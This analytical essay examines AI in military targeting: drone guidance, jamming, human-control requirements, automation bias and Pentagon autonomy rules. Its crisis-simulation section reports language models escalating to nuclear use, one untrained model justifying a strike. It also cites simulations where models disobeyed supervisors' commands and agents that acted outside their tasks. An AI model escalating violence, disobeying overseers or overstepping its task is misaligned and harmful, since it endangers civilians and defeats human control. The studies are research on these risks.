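5. A munition receives a coordinate, or a picture of one object, and attacks it.

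The munition in the last step can be very simple. The intelligence is in the second and third steps, in software that may be hundreds of kilometres from the target. But the munition then depends on receiving the right information, which jamming can prevent.

Ukraine's software for this is called Delta. CSIS traces it to 2016, when volunteers drew a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. Developers added functions as front-line units requested them. Delta now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilian reports sent through a chatbot. It keeps drones out of one another's way, helps to tell friend from enemy and applies AI analysis to live video. Ukraine has about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month, and Bondar and Mande think such a force would be unmanageable without a common program. Russia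 is urgently building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use another system, Glaz/Groza, which civilians started.

The American program closest to Delta is Maven, whose accuracy and role in the Minab strike are in dispute. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary made it a program of record, and in effect the central system in the Pentagon's plan to connect all the armed services. Bondar and Mande think it is poorly suited to that role. Maven's builders designed it for intelligence and targeting, so it gives commanders a shared picture of the enemy but does not plan missions, keep aircraft apart or direct thousands of drones in real time. Each service is building its own software on top of Maven or alongside it, and each drone maker sells software for its own drones.

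The Pentagon also seems willing to let software do more of the targeting. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 the department approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon should count targeting software as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. They note that the Pentagon's definition already depends on what a system does rather than what it consists of. Their version would cover "any agent" that has this ability, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They expect software to gain this ability soon, but they say Delta has not removed people from the decision,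 since a typical drone mission in Ukraine still includes a commander who decides whether to attack.

The Patriot missile system is a good precedent for their argument. A computer on the ground, rather than the interceptor, chooses which aircraft to attack, and in automatic mode the battery is still an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A drone that takes its targets from a distant server differs mainly in how far it is from the computer.

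Without this wider reading, some weapons fit none of the Pentagon's categories. Suppose engineers move the program that selects targets from an attack drone to a server. The server picks a truck and sends its coordinates to the drone, which flies there and explodes. The drone by itself is not an autonomous weapon, because it didn't select the target. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because no human operator selected the truck. The definition makes sense here only if the server and the drone count as one system.

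In one passage, however, Bondar and Mande propose a far broader scope for the directive, covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that translates intercepted messages can lead to a kill, and so can one that schedules fuel for bombers. If senior officials had to review all of these as weapons, the review would soon become a formality.

The test of whether a system selects and engages targets is more workable, but it excludes software that only recommends them. The Minab strike suggests that this omission matters. Officials reportedly listed overreliance on AI among the causes, though nobody has shown that Maven launched anything there by itself. Such software probably needs its own testing and record-keeping requirements, whether or not the Pentagon calls it a weapon.

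The CSIS paper also argues for moving faster, but its claims about Russia are inconsistent. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded a drone that can work from a goal alone, but they later urge the United States to start experimenting because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". They may mean drones like the V2U. Their case for changing the definition doesn't depend on the claim about Russia.

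### A simple munition directed by a capable model

The principle that weapons should do only what they are told requires the orders to come from a human commander. A cheap drone that flies to whatever coordinates a language model sends is simple and follows orders, but it doesn't meet this requirement if the model chose the coordinates, because the most important order didn't come from a human.

The principle has to apply to everything between the sensor and the warhead. Otherwise, an army could satisfy it by moving the computer from the drone to a truck and connecting the two by radio. The same program would choose the same targets, and people nearby would be no safer. Just Security similarly suggests that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms more than in any one weapon.

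The case is different if an officer chooses each target and the model only prepares the options. As long as the officer can examine the evidence and reject the options, a human is giving the orders. It is less clear whether this satisfies the demand for low intelligence. That demand allows as much intelligence as the task needs, and turning thousands of untidy reports into a list of possible targets requires a broad ability to interpret information. Someone who accepts the principle could therefore reasonably accept a capable model in this role.

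Separating the model from the munition brings some safety. A drone that can only fly to a coordinate cannot choose another target if the intended one has gone. Staff can check the coordinate against a map of schools before launch, and a record of it survives the explosion. A commander who stops trusting the model can disconnect it and keep using the drones.

The weakness is that one error can spread to every munition the model directs. If the model mistakes a common type of farm lorry for a rocket launcher and nobody notices, 200 drones that do only what they are told may attack farm lorries.

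### Language models in simulated crises

A model at headquarters could also influence whether a crisis becomes a war, and researchers have used games to study how models behave in that position. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment, in which a single language model played all eight imaginary countries in each simulation. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

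They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and averaged the totals across countries. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the whole game. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in a scenario that began with no conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7% of its actions. It explained one attack by saying, "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, but the contrast suggests that such training can greatly change how often a model takes violent actions.

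*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

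At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
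| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two simulated accidents) |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of its games against other models. An evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

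But the rules encouraged escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a player who made concessions could expect to lose territory. The scenarios added to the pressure, for instance by giving a rising power an opportunity that might not come again. The absence of concessions is therefore partly a result of the game's design. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that the victory conditions are artificial.

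A much larger study from August found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

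GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so differences between models cannot explain the whole contrast. Some of it comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides some 32 decisions. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%.

A tendency that looks tiny in single answers can therefore become large over a long crisis. Much of the remaining difference, between 48% and 95%, probably comes from Payne's rules and from each side's escalation provoking the other.

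For a commander who wants advice, the larger study's most worrying result may be that the models' answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often.

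Neither study had human players for comparison, and neither can show how often a model would give such advice in a real headquarters. Jensen and colleagues gave the models single multiple-choice questions, with no chance to ask for more information or consult an ally. A staff officer would give a model different instructions, real documents and follow-up questions, and would discuss its answer with other people. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models to study theories of international relations, also says it does not aim to show that the models behave like human leaders or states.

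A game can still show that a model can behave in a certain way, and that a small change in the situation can trigger that behaviour. This is enough to disprove a claim that a model will never recommend escalation, but not to estimate how often it will. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes other simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to shape what those people read than to make the decisions. For that role, Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that staff will use, with its instructions, documents and tools, because it may behave differently from the model alone.

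### Surprise, plain language and large numbers of drones

A general-purpose model could help most when something happens that nobody prepared for. A tank classifier has no category for a column of tractors towing damaged armoured vehicles off a battlefield. A general-purpose model has learned about tractors, towing and retreat, and might work out what is going on.

But testers have no results for situations that surprise them. A model that can find a way round an obstacle can also do things that nobody authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, which found that agents in an evaluation had acted well outside their task. A commander might therefore use a model to notice that a situation is unusual, but have the weapon stop and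 wait for a person instead of letting the model improvise an attack. Unreliability was also Anthropic's main objection, in its dispute with the Pentagon, to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

Another attraction is that officers could command drones in plain language, without learning a new control panel for each type. The Pentagon's orchestrator project aims to make this possible, with software that has to work with vehicles from different makers, in the air, on land and at sea. According to Breaking Defense, the competing companies were to face harder tests in stages over about six months. Newsroom America reported on 19 November that the Pentagon would publish the results when the competition ended. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how often the software misunderstands an order.

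The risk is that a model may respond to wording that the officer considers unimportant. In Jensen and colleagues' study, adding two sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised one model's rate of nuclear threats and use by eight percentage points, though most models changed little. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

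These experiments concerned advice in a crisis. Turning an order into drone commands is a more limited job that testers can examine directly. They could phrase the same order in twenty ways, using different accents and background noise if officers will speak it, and check that the software produces the same targets, boundary and time limit each time. If it doesn't, they have found a fault before the software is used in combat.

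The most pressing reason for armies to want such software is the number of people needed to operate drones. CSIS estimates that Russian and Ukrainian forces typically use three to six people to get one small attack drone to its target. At that rate, 1,000 drones in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. Even a wealthy army would struggle to train and protect that many, so a program that let one person direct a whole group of drones would be a great advantage.

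That doesn't mean the program has to be a general-purpose model. Conventional software can do much of what Delta does, such as keeping drones apart and showing everyone the same map, and the Hungarian method can assign drones to known targets. A language model may be the easiest way for an officer to use these programs, but it doesn't have to replace them.

Handing over more of the work also leaves the officer less time for each decision. If 200 drones each need one decision every ten minutes, the officer has three seconds per decision. To allow more time, an army could leave routes and spacing to the model, and use fewer drones at once where each attack needs careful thought.

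An army can also keep the model from changing the limits on an attack. The officer could set the boundary, the permitted types of target and the maximum number of strikes in separate fields, and a small conventional program could enforce them. The model could then rearrange the swarm freely, but it could not send a drone across the boundary by misreading a sentence. It might still pick the wrong vehicle inside the boundary, so a person should choose the targets wherever civilians may be present.

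## Whether direct human command can be kept in combat

A person can choose a weapon's targets only if orders can reach the weapon, there is enough time to decide, and somebody is free to do so. In combat, enemies jam radio links, missiles cover the last kilometre to a ship in seconds, and armies want to use more drones than they have pilots.

### Jamming and terminal guidance

Small attack drones in Ukraine mostly fly by remote control. The pilot steers by radio, wearing goggles that show video from the drone's camera. Bondar and Mande of CSIS call the need for this link the "one critical weakness" that today's unmanned systems share. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by broadcasting strong radio noise on the drone's frequencies. An earlier CSIS study by Bondar, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews.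 It describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres, and larger ones that cover wide areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones.

A supplier can break the link too. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays a report that after three days every mission using the service had failed.

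Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack without the link. Drone makers told CSIS that one of the most widely used systems is the VGI-9, which works like this:

1. The pilot enters a PIN code and flies the drone towards the target area.
2. If jamming breaks up the signal on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has left the jammed area.
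3. The pilot finds a target in the video, confirms it and locks the software on to it.
4. The software follows the target and steers the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weak spot.

Interviewees told CSIS that drones hit their targets about 10 to 20% of the time without such guidance and 70 to 80% of the time with it. If the true rates were 15% and 75%, and the attempts were independent, an army wanting a 90% chance of at least one hit would need 15 drones without guidance but only two with it.

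Those rates come from soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell guidance systems, and nobody seems to have tested them in a controlled trial. Highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50% of the time without guidance, so part of the improvement comes from offsetting poor piloting rather than from defeating jammers. A "hit" can also mean reaching the tank but missing its vulnerable part. But even doubling the hit rate would matter a great deal to an army short of people, and Ukraine has adopted guidance systems for that reason. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, dates their large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on medium-range ones.

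Terminal guidance fits the principle that weapons should do only what they are told fairly well, because the pilot still chooses the individual target, such as a truck, and the software only has to follow it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a terminal guidance module for $50 to $100.

Once the link is jammed, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes a minute to cover the last kilometre. If the jammer reaches 300 metres, the pilot can stop the attack during the first 42 seconds but not during the last 18. A child who runs up to the truck in those last seconds will probably die, although a pilot with a working link might have turned the drone away.

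A more serious worry is that the same hardware can be made to choose its own targets. Another Ukrainian product, ZIR, detects infantry, trucks, tanks and civilian cars by itself from about a kilometre away. Its makers want a drone that flies to a zone, finds targets there and attacks them without communication. Once software can recognise a truck and steer into it, removing the pilot's confirmation is a small engineering step.

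Ukraine had not taken that step as a general practice when CSIS did its interviews. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found in June that drones with machine-learning guidance still generally needed an operator to identify the target. Russia has gone further with the V2U. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, and Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones over Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets, since autonomous guidance can also mean navigating to a fixed address without satellites.

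### Fibre-optic drones

An army can also replace the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass fibre about as thin as a hair, which carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. Jammers cannot affect this link, and the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* adds that such drones are hard to detect electronically. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, which draws on 38 interviews, reports that the Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov first documented Russian fibre-optic drones in March 2024.

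Drones controlled through a cable are the strongest evidence that jamming need not end direct command. The drone does not need to recognise anything, and the pilot can change course or call off the attack at any time while the cable holds. Crews also land these drones beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass. A drone used this way does much the same job as a mine, except that a person watches the road and can let a bus go by.

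But the cable has drawbacks. A spool can weigh more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives, and trees can snag the fibre. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), Ukrainian crews described shortages and faulty spools. In January 2026, most units' fibre-optic drones had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres, and Molloy cites reports that Russia is extending them to 65.

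Use of fibre-optic drones has still grown quickly. An officer told Ukrainska Pravda in January that they made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front. By September they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The January and September figures cover different forces, so they can't be compared directly.

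A control cable cannot reach a refinery 1,250 kilometres away, but an attack on a refinery depends less on live control because the target cannot move. One operator of Ukraine's Liutyi, a long-range attack drone, told CSIS that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that sets out the mission minute by minute. People have made nearly all the important decisions before take-off. Direct command is hardest to keep when the target is moving, beyond the reach of cable and behind heavy jamming. A commander may then have to choose between letting the drone search by itself and letting the target go.

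### Phalanx and the last seconds

Even a perfect link is little use if there is no time to send an order. Phalanx, a six-barrelled gun with its own radar, has been fitted to US Navy warships since 1980. It is a ship's last defence, with an effective range of about 1.5 kilometres. In automatic mode it searches for objects, calculates from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship, fires up to 75 rounds a second and stops when the threat is gone.

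A radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying five metres above the waves until the missile is about 27 kilometres away, because the Earth's curve hides it.

| | Missile at 300 metres a second | Missile at 900 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Last 1.5 kilometres | 5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

If a crew spends 30 seconds identifying a missile, the slower one will come nine kilometres closer and the faster one will hit the ship before they finish.

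A supervisor who is already watching Phalanx can press a stop button within five seconds, but can't investigate in that time whether the object is really a missile. The supervisor's useful decisions come earlier: whether to switch on automatic mode, when to switch it off, and how to keep friendly aircraft out of the way. Human control over Phalanx therefore consists mostly of setting the conditions in which it operates.

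Leaving a ship's defensive gun on standby can go wrong, and so can letting it fire automatically. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. The gun might not have saved them, since the ship's structure may have blocked its view. In February 1991, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to distract a missile, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

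The demand that a person approve each attack, if applied strictly, would leave ships almost defenceless against fast missiles. But the need for Phalanx, an automatic shipboard gun, does not justify autonomy everywhere. Phalanx stays on the ship, attacks only fast objects that come close, and usually has few civilians around it. Speed is a much weaker argument for automatic attack than for automatic defence, because an army that sends drones against a tank formation can usually choose when to begin and so has more time to decide.

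Signal delay is a problem for pilots of attack drones. CSIS's interviewees described lags of two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres. Terminal guidance mostly solves this, because the pilot still chooses the truck but the software can react at once to its movements.

### One officer and many drones

A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable normally needs its own pilot, so the cable doesn't ease the shortage of pilots. Britain's Defence Investment Plan promises swarms as part of the answer. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes these as software and hardware that together let one operator control several vehicles.

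An army with millions of drones could probably still have a human decide on each attack. Ukraine allocated money for 9 million drones in 2026, or about 25,000 a day. If every one of them carried out an attack and an officer spent five minutes on each decision, the decisions would take about 2,050 hours a day, the work of some 260 officers on eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for an army of hundreds of thousands. Flying the drones takes far more people, and software can take over the flying while officers still decide on each attack.

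The real difficulty is that decisions arrive in bunches. If a drone can work alone for *T* seconds and then needs *t* seconds of attention, one person can look after at most

*N* = 1 + *T*/*t*

drones, and only if their requests are perfectly spaced. With ten minutes of independent flight and 30 seconds for each decision, *N* is 21. But if 20 drones reach their targets together, the last one waits nine and a half minutes for an answer. By then the target may have gone, or the drone may have run out of power.

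An army can spread out the arrivals, put more officers on duty during a large attack, or have an officer approve a specific group of targets before launch. All of these have drawbacks, so a commander under fire will be tempted to shorten the time for each decision instead. That time can fall from five minutes to five seconds while the rule still requires human approval.

### Experiments on automation bias

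A five-second approval may add very little human control. People tend to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads people to do nothing when the machine fails to warn them, or to act on advice that is wrong.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

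Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. In the researchers' model, the probability of switching was 20% for people with the least, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Trust seems to rise with a little familiarity, then fall as people learn more and become more careful.

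These figures measure willingness to switch, and switching isn't always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to a tested algorithm. The experiment is better evidence about who trusts AI than about how often an officer would approve a bad strike.

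In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, and the civilians 23%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

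Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that military education may help people use AI well. It may, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft (77% correct in practice, against 52%), so they needed advice less. They were students earning a little course credit, and they were not under fire. Their trust in a "thoroughly tested" label would protect civilians only if the label were accurate.

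More accurate software may make human supervision worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations a day from software that makes one mistake in 1,000 will see a mistake about once every 20 working days, and few people will check as carefully after weeks of correct recommendations as they did at first.

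Armies could measure this by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the officers catch. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, using pictures of bags with fake weapons in them. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the software's confidence, the model's name and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each before approving. A second officer would review the riskier strikes. In the article's scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike and a legal adviser has 30, and these steps would use up much of that time.

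### The USS Vincennes

People can also make mistakes by disregarding information from a machine. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The airliner was on a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but one of the ship's crew reported a military code, which had probably come from another aircraft on the ground. The crew sent radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

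Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine. They write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian airliner. This slightly overstates what Aegis did, since it had recorded the climb and the civilian code, but the crew had to put them together. Its large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it from smaller displays or hear it from someone else.

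The crew of the USS Vincennes had formal control throughout, and far more time than a Phalanx supervisor has, but they misread correct data and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The Patriot crew that destroyed a British Tornado in 2003 trusted incorrect information from their system. Requiring a human decision doesn't prevent either error. Showing the word "climbing" beside the aircraft's symbol on the Vincennes's display might have done more for the people on Flight 655 than giving the crew another minute to decide.

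### Lavender

The best-known claim that human approval became a formality concerns Lavender, software that Israel's army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

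The army called the figures "baseless in fact". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it".

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they attribute the outcome to how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the army has an obvious interest in denying the account. Without records of individual strikes, outsiders cannot determine how long the reviews took.

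If Abraham's sources are right, the reviews could not have caught most errors, because knowing that someone is a man barely helps to establish whether he is a fighter. A shortage of time was not an adequate excuse, since 50 officers working eight hours a day could have spent 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about a month.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the humans had real control and used it permissively. A commander who accepts names at a lower confidence level has given a broad order, and software that follows it is obeying. Lavender would then be a poor example of machines escaping human command, though the strikes would be no less harmful to the people it misidentified.

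### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

If human approval can be so cursory, who is to blame when an attack kills the wrong people? The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody is to blame when the weapon is truly autonomous, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

1. It is permissible to fight a war only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths it causes. The people killed are owed at least that much.
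2. If an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, the candidates are its designers, the commander who sent it and the weapon itself.
3. Designers are not responsible if they warned users about the weapon's limits, because they neither control nor predict what it later chooses to do.
4. The commander is not responsible either, because the commander's orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
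5. The weapon cannot be responsible, because punishing it would make no sense. It cannot suffer.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow's argument concerns machines that learn and make their own choices, so it does not cover mines or homing missiles. He compares these learning machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are not fit to bear the blame themselves.

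The fourth premise is the weakest. We hold people responsible for risks they knowingly take, even when they can't predict the exact result. An owner who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, though he didn't choose which one. A commander who sends out an unpredictable weapon is in a similar position, and the less predictable the weapon is, the more reckless it is to use it near civilians.

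That reply does not cover the case where a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon within its approved limits and it still does something terrible that nobody could have expected. Then there may be nobody to blame. But the same is true when a properly made shell has a hidden fault, and few people think this makes artillery wrong to use, which counts against the first premise. Sparrow can answer that his machine, unlike a faulty shell, makes a choice. Whether that difference matters depends on whether one thinks a machine's selection of a target is a choice in the relevant sense or only a complicated malfunction.

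Sparrow's worry applies more widely if responsibility means answering for what happened rather than deserving punishment. The loss of the Tornado showed that such responsibility can be spread among many people, whether or not a machine makes its own choices.

### Two conditions for control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that human control doesn't depend on someone pressing a button at the last moment.

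- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the commander's reason for attacking no longer holds, the system's behaviour should change.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

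An officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a strike recommended by software they don't understand may fail the tracing condition, even though they signed the order. A Phalanx crew can meet both conditions without approving each shot if the captain understands the gun and switches it on only when anything fast and close is very likely to be a missile.

A simple weapon can fail the tracking condition completely. An officer lays anti-tank mines to stop an armoured attack. The attack never comes, the two sides sign a ceasefire, and farmers return with their tractors. The reasons for the mines are gone, but their fuzes still respond only to weight. The officer may fully understand the mines and accept full responsibility for them, so the mines can meet the tracing condition and still be out of control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense.

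Here is how some other weapons fare, though the judgments depend on how people use them.

| Weapon | Responds to the relevant reasons? | Traceable to someone who understands it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPS-guided bomb | Until release, through the crew | Yes, if someone checked the coordinates |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Until the link fails | Yes, the pilot who locked on |
| Fibre-optic drone | While the cable holds, through the pilot | Yes, the pilot |
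| Drone whose targets a language model chooses | Perhaps to many of them | Doubtful, since nobody can fully explain the model's choices |

The two conditions are hard to meet together. A weapon needs more intelligence to respond to more reasons by itself, and that usually makes it harder for anyone to understand. The tracking condition is also vague about whose reasons count. A commander may want a bridge destroyed, while the law gives a reason to wait until a train has crossed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the relevant reasons are moral ones, but an engineer still has to turn that into a test the weapon can pass or fail.

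They count the people around a machine as part of the system, so an army can satisfy both conditions with a simple weapon. For example, a fibre-optic drone's pilot can land it in a field on learning of a ceasefire. If the cable snaps, the pilot can no longer control the drone, so its designers can make it disarm itself unless the pilot has already locked it on to a target.

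## Rules that limit autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons probably does not cover a fibre-optic drone that its pilot steers all the way to the target, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. If engineers add software that lets the drone keep following a truck the pilot has picked, even after the cable snaps, the directive applies, but the drone still needs no special approval. If the software may pick the truck itself, three senior officials must approve the drone before the military develops it, and three must approve it again before troops use it in war.

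When the Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, no other country had published so detailed a policy, according to Human Rights Watch. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to police forces, border agencies or the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes.

### Two rounds of approval

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that flies to an area of 20 square kilometres and, for half an hour, attacks any tank of a certain model it finds there. Nobody selects the particular tank, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. Under the Department of Defense directive, the drone would go through these steps.

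1. The Army works out whether the drone needs senior approval. It can ask a working group of policy officials, engineers, testers, lawyers and Joint Staff officers for advice. If the Army decides that a weapon is exempt, Pentagon guidance is supposed to make it document why.
2. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. All three have to approve it.
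3. The Army builds and tests the drone.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review the drone again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. All three have to approve it.
5. After fielding, the Army monitors the drone. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

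Paul Selva was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when he spoke against machines that decide to kill. A successor who shared his view could single-handedly stop such a weapon.

The first review isn't required until a programme is about to enter formal development. This happens at a decision point called Milestone B in the largest programmes, and after engineers have reviewed a preliminary design in others. A laboratory can therefore build and fly an experimental tank-hunter without approval from any of the three officials. But it needs their approval before giving the prototype to troops to use in a war, because the directive counts a prototype as fielded once it is in operational use.

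At the first review, the officials look mostly at designs and plans. They must confirm that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The drone must be designed to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or to stop or ask for input if it can't. The design and planned tactics must account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. The Army also needs a realistic test plan, protection against tampering and a preliminary legal review.

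At the second review, the Army has to show that the plans worked. It needs trained operators, controls they can readily understand, a completed legal review and test results that cover possible enemy action. It also has to show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it does something unintended.

None of this directly limits how intelligent a weapon can be. The directive comes closest by requiring weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. A tank classifier can meet that standard more easily than a general-purpose model, but an engineer could also give a large model a well-defined use, and the directive doesn't rule that out.

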